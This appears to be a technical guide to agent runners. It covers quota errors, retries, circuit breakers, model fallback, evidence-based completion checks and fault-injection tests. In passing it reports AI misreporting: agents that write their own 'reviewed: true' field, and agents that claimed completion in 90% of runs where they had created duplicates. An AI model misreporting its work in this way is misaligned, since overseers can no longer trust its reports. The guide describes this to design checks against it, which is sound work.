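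A typed error is also less useful when one category covers limits that need different responses. Genkit's sample code treats the status `ResourceExhausted` as an overload and suggests trying again "in a moment". Google's older interface also sends that status for daily and monthly limits, so the actual wait can be weeks. Qoder's *Errors and error codes* lists separate codes for a daily limit, a team's credits and a user's own credits, each with a different remedy.

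### When the loop may stop

The loop ends normally only if the outcome is `COMPLETE` and the stop reason is `end_turn`. Otherwise, it continues the work or passes the outcome to the runner.

```python
def run_agent(messages):                             # agent loop
    continued = 0
    while True:
        out = call_with_retries(messages)
        if out.kind == COMPLETE and out.message.stop_reason == "tool_use":
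            messages += [out.message, run_tools(out.message.tool_calls)]
        elif out.kind == INCOMPLETE and continued < 3:
            messages = continue_from(messages, out)
            continued += 1
        else:
            return out                               # finished, or the reason it stopped
```

`continue_from` handles each kind of interruption differently. If the stream broke, it runs the tool calls that arrived intact. If the response was paused, it sends the response back. If reasoning used up all the output, it raises the output limit.

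An empty `end_turn` counts as `COMPLETE` here because the full response arrived. The loop cannot distinguish a model that stopped too early from one that had finished, so the runner has to check.

### What counts as done

The runner checks for evidence that each item in the task was completed. For a bug fix, the items might be a new commit and a passing test run. For a review, each file has its own item.

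```python
def run_task(task):                                  # runner
    limit = shared_limits[task.quota]                # one record for every agent
    if limit.closed():
        return save(task, "waiting for quota", until=limit.resets_at)

    save(task, "running")
    end = run_agent(task.messages)
    missing = [item for item in task.items if not evidence_for(item)]

    if end.kind == COMPLETE and task.items and not missing:
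        save(task, "done")
    elif end.kind == QUOTA_SPENT:
        limit.close(until=end.resets_at)
        save(task, "waiting for quota", missing, until=end.resets_at)
    elif end.kind in {COMPLETE, INCOMPLETE, RETRYABLE} and task.retries < 2:
        task.retries += 1
        save(task, "pending", missing)
    elif len(missing) < len(task.items):
        save(task, "partial", missing, cause=end)
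    else:
        save(task, "failed", missing, cause=end)
```

The code uses six states.

| State | Meaning | How the task leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Ready to start, or to continue with missing items | An agent becomes free |
| Running | An agent is working on it | The agent ends, for whatever reason |
| Waiting for quota | The limit is closed; finished items are safe | The quota resets, or somebody pays or raises the limit |
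| Partial | Automatic attempts are over and some work is verified, but not the whole task | A person accepts the rest as missing, or restarts it |
| Failed | Automatic attempts are over and no item has evidence | A person fixes the cause and restarts it |
| Done | The agent ended normally and every item has evidence | It doesn't |

A task counts as done only if the agent's run ended normally and there is evidence that the work is complete. In the four-call bug fix, if the fourth call is refused, the task stays waiting even though the fix is in place and the tests pass. After the quota resets, one more call produces the closing sentence and the task is done. The runner could skip that call, but passing tests don't always cover everything the user requested. An agent that has to fix two bugs and runs out of quota after the first may already have a commit and a passing test suite, with the second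 bug still unfixed.

If a task ends normally with items missing, the runner restarts it with a new message that lists those items. Anthropic suggests sending a new user message after an empty end of turn, and the restart message also serves that purpose.

Without the condition `task.items`, a task with an empty list would count as done because nothing is missing from it. A failed directory listing could produce such a list. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call a check "vacuous" if it passes because its subject is absent. They found 47 vacuous checks in their own published catalogue of agent tasks, all of which had passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations in predefined formats, so it never examined invented ones in other formats.

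A strict check can still fail through "self-attestation", where the agent supplies the value being tested. For example, the agent might write the field `reviewed: true` in a review record itself. The runner should compare the record with something the agent can't edit, such as the runner's own log of the files the agent opened.

In their design, a separate checker that the agent can't modify decides whether a task is done, and the agent's own claim to have finished has no effect. The checker gives one of three verdicts: pass, reject or unable to check. If the output file is missing, the verdict is "reject", because producing the file was the agent's job. If a test program that the runner should have supplied is missing, the verdict is "unable to check", and repeating the agent's work won't help. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that an agent harness DeepSeek released in August 2026 instead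 relies on what its documentation calls "worker self-declaration".

### Retrying and waiting

For a short rate limit or an overload, `call_with_retries` waits and resends, for longer each time. Dreadnode's *Errors & retries* gives a typical formula, where *n* is the attempt number, *b* is one second by default, and *r* is a random delay between zero and *b*:

wait = *b* × 2<sup>*n*</sup> + *r*

Dreadnode allows eight tries and 300 seconds by default. The random part of its delay never exceeds one second, so if a provider refuses fifty agents at once, they will all retry within about a second of each other, even after a one-minute wait. A random delay that grows with the wait would spread them out better. Any `retry-after` value from the provider sets the minimum wait, as in OpenClaw's *Model failover*.

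Retries in different layers multiply. Anthropic's SDK automatically retries twice, so each call can produce three requests. If the loop makes ten attempts and the runner starts the task three times, one failing call can cause 90 requests. It is better to turn off retries in the SDK and count attempts in one place.

The job also needs a limit on its total number of attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that if a test step can send work back to a coding step and restore its attempts, the two steps can restart each other forever without either reaching its own limit. Their design sets one limit on such repairs for the whole job. With at most *R* repairs, the total number of attempts is at most (*R* + 1) times the sum of the steps' own limits. A job with 12 steps and three attempts each makes at most 36 attempts without repairs, and 108 with two.

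When a quota runs out, the runner should save the reset time and stop the agent. A process that sleeps until the quota resets may not survive a restart, and its task appears to be running while it waits. OpenClaw avoids part of this problem by limiting waits inside the Anthropic and OpenAI SDKs to 60 seconds and handling longer ones itself. Claude Code can wait in an open session and continue the task after the reset. Anthropic's desktop app has a similar option for the session limit but not the weekly one (Anthropic, 2026).

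An empty balance has no reset time, so the runner should notify somebody once and leave the task waiting with no set time to resume. Warp's *API error codes* similarly separates errors that the user has to fix from faults on Warp's side. A lack of credits or a spent budget puts a task in the state `FAILED`, while Warp's own faults lead to `ERROR`. Each error also has a true-or-false `retryable` field. A company's gateway can also signal that clients should not retry. Anthropic's gateway marks a reached spend cap with `x-should-retry: false`, and Claude Code then shows the error in the terminal without retrying.

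Waiting for the quota to reset doesn't use up one of the task's two retries, since the agent made no error. But a task that needs more than a day's quota to save its first result would exhaust the quota every day and never finish. The runner should mark a task as failed if it uses a full period's quota without adding evidence for any item.

### One limit for every agent

When one agent gets an error because the quota is spent, the others should not each have to hit the same error. A circuit breaker is software that blocks calls to a failing service, then lets one test call through after a while. If that call succeeds, normal calls resume, and if it fails, the block stays in place. In the runner above, `shared_limits` acts as the circuit breaker. After the first `QUOTA_SPENT`, it stops new tasks that depend on that limit from starting.

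In the earlier example of an overnight queue, the runner marked the last 140 tasks as done without doing any work on them. With a breaker, at most four tasks would be in progress when the quota ran out, and at least 136 would still be in the queue the next morning.

The circuit breaker needs a separate record for each limit. If only the Opus allowance on a Claude subscription has run out, agents using other models can continue, but an empty balance stops them all. OpenClaw handles the two cases differently. A rate limit can pause one model for 30 seconds, then one minute, then five, while a billing failure disables the credentials for all models, initially for ten minutes. But OpenClaw stores this state in a separate database for each agent, so a team of agents on one account would also need a shared record.

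The test call should perform a real task, because free calls can succeed on an empty account. After the quota resets, one agent can take the next waiting task while the others wait for its result. When the balance is empty, an occasional test call is a reasonable exception to the rule against retrying, because it lets work resume after a payment without anyone restarting the runner.

A few consecutive `UNKNOWN` outcomes from different tasks should also make the circuit breaker stop new tasks. If the breaker reacted only to errors it recognises, every task in the queue would fail when a quota error was reworded.

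### Switching to another model

Instead of waiting, the runner can switch to a model with a separate quota. This keeps work moving, but the second model may be weaker. Parfenov (2026), in *You Fixed the Rate Limits. Now Your Agent Fails Quietly*, distinguishes uptime from correct uptime and notes that a commit from a fallback model looks the same in Git as any other.

The risk of switching to a fallback model depends on how well the runner can check the result. If the fallback model fixes a bug and a good test passes, it matters little which model wrote the fix. A security review has no such test, and a weaker model may report a file as clean when the usual model would have found a hole. For these reviews, it is safer to wait for the usual model or mark the file for a second review.

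How long a model switch lasts also matters. Claude Code's `fallbackModel` setting, which covers overloads and some server errors, applies only to the current turn, according to Tsukuboshi's *I investigated the fallback model settings (fallbackModel) in Claude Code* (2026). OpenClaw also returns to the selected model on the next turn. In Claude's chat app, a conversation that switches models after a safety block stays on the less capable one, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A manual switch can also outlast the problem that prompted it, because a resumed session generally keeps the model it was using when Claude Code saved it (Anthropic, *Model configuration*). Somebody who moved to Sonnet to get past an Opus limit may therefore still be using Sonnet when they resume the session a week later.

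For each affected item, the runner should save the model it requested, the model that answered, the reason for the switch, and the time. OpenClaw logs both models and the reason, and tells users in private chats when a fallback begins and ends. The `modelUsage` field of Claude Code's result lists the models that actually ran. If the user has chosen a specific model for a session, OpenClaw reports the failure instead of switching, which is a sensible default whenever the choice of model was deliberate.

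### A review of 120 files

Suppose a runner reviews 120 files for security holes overnight, in 12 batches of 10. After each batch, it posts its findings as a comment on the pull request. The quota runs out after batch 7 and resets at 05:00.

| Batches | Response | Faulty runner | Repaired runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Findings for each file | Counts 70 files, 21 with problems | Saves 70 records and marks seven batches done |
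| 8 | 429, quota spent | Reads an empty answer, counts ten clean files | Saves "waiting for quota" and closes the limit |
| 9–12 | Faulty runner: 429 each time; repaired runner: no request sent | Counts 40 more clean files | Leaves all four waiting |
| Report | | 120 files reviewed, problems in 21 | 70 reviewed, problems in 21; 50 waiting until 05:00 |

The faulty transport turns the 429 for batch 8 into an empty string. The parser extracts no findings from it, and the runner adds ten to its count of reviewed files because it counts files sent rather than files for which it received a review. The next four batches fail the same way within seconds. If problems are as common in the last 50 files as in the first 70, about 15 of those 50 contain one, although the runner reported them all as clean.

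The repaired transport returns `QUOTA_SPENT` with the reset time. The runner finds none of the ten records expected from batch 8 and blocks further requests, so batches 9 to 12 are never sent. If the quota had run out after four files in batch 8, the report would list 74 files as reviewed and 46 as waiting, and the next attempt at batch 8 would include only the six missing files.

The saved progress might look like this:

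```text
batch 7   done                10 of 10 records   comment review-42/7: sent, no reply
batch 8   waiting for quota    0 of 10 records   comment: not sent
```

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that progress records for long tasks store results with their evidence and list outstanding checks separately. Batch 7 has an outstanding check because the runner sent the comment, but the connection timed out before the server confirmed it.

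Shortly after 05:00, the runner deals with that comment first. Posting it again could leave two copies on the pull request, and assuming it arrived could lose the findings, so the runner searches the pull request for the identifier `review-42/7` and posts the comment only if it isn't there. It then lets one agent take batch 8, lifts the limit if that works, and finishes the remaining batches. Before reporting 120 files as reviewed, it compares each file's hash with the one in its record. If somebody had edited four of the first 70 files during the night, it would review those four again.

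Searching for the result of an earlier request before resending it doesn't always prevent duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents in 25,930 simulated runs with faults such as lost replies. When a search could show whether the first request had worked, leading models told to act exactly once created duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was delayed and arrived after the search, they created duplicates in 56% of runs, because the search found nothing and they sent the request again.

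An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that a server that supports it carries out the request at most once, even if the agent retries. When every service in the simulation accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it when they retried. The runner should therefore create and save the key before the first attempt. It shouldn't ask the agent whether a request was carried out twice, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had created a duplicate.

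A refused model call is safe to resend because no model ran, but restarting the surrounding work from the beginning can repeat tool calls that already succeeded. Genkit saves the tool calls from completed rounds, so a resumed turn doesn't repeat them. But if one tool call fails, Genkit discards the whole round, including calls that succeeded. If one of those posted a comment, the resumed agent may post it again.

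### Tests with deliberate faults

Ordinary use rarely triggers these paths, so developers have to cause the failures on purpose. Four tests cover the main cases.

| Injected fault | Outcome | Expected state | Also check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 429 without `retry-after`, with the code for a reached spend cap | `QUOTA_SPENT` | Waiting for quota | The runner sent one request and started no other task |
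| Status 200, then an overload event before any text | `RETRYABLE` | Done if a retry works; failed if the fault persists | The error's cause is in the record |
| Stream cut off after the first of two tool calls | `INCOMPLETE` | Done, once every item has evidence | The first tool ran exactly once |
| `end_turn` with no content | `COMPLETE` | Done if the work exists; failed if two more attempts also produce nothing | The new attempt includes a new message |

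The first test needs a second version without the spend-cap code, because a short throttle can also lack `retry-after`. In that version, the software should make a limited number of attempts and then record a failure.

Tests should inject the fault below the transport, for example from a small local server that imitates the provider, because replacing `call_model` with a fake would skip the code most likely to lose the error. The AgentChaos toolkit injects faults into the HTTP layer without changing the agent, according to its page *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*. Its results support testing quiet faults first. AgentChaos (2026) found that the most severe faults were not the most harmful, because truncated and empty responses spread through a system unnoticed. Attempts to diagnose truncation were right only 4.3% of the time.

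Random fault injection can miss the important cases. Empty responses make up 2% of the faults in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. At that rate, a test with 50 random faults would have a 36% chance of including no empty responses. The injector for tool faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) uses a fixed random seed and logs every call, so a developer can repeat a failure exactly.

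The evidence check needs tests too. A developer can delete a review record or revert a commit, then confirm that the runner no longer reports the task as done. These tests become less informative as developers fix whatever they reveal. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, none accepted any of 209 deliberately damaged results, but the same checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of results damaged in new ways.

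AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault injection at least monthly. Other AWS guidance makes failure-handling tests a required step that can block a release. The four tests above need no real model, so they can run with every change.

### Cost and partial work

The checks in the pseudocode cost little because reading a stop reason, counting commits and comparing two lists take no model calls. Running a test suite takes longer, but a coding agent usually needs to do that anyway. False alarms cost more because they make the runner repeat finished work.

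Strict rules about what a model must write can also stop agents that were doing well. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compares two stopping rules on 336 replayed agent runs. One relied on a status marker written by the model and ended the session if the marker was missing. It ended 114 runs correctly, but cut off 62 for lack of a marker and stopped 8 too early. The other rule judged progress from the state of the environment, and ended 164 runs correctly with neither kind of error. Fewer than half the runs ended correctly even under the second rule, so a good stopping rule can't make up for an agent that doesn't finish.

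The design above keeps partial work. In the 120-file review, a developer can start fixing the 21 files with problems at once, and only the label on the other 50 changes. The design works less well for some tasks, such as a request to explain how a module works, which leaves no file or test to check. A person can read the explanation and accept it, which takes almost no effort in an interactive session, but an unattended task has to wait for that person.

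Treating unknown results as failures can also stop work unnecessarily. If a provider adds a harmless new stop reason overnight, the first few tasks will fail and the breaker will hold the rest until somebody updates the list. The team loses a night's work, but the queue is intact and the log contains the unfamiliar stop reason. A runner that accepted the unknown value might have finished every task, or it might have recorded 200 empty ones as done.
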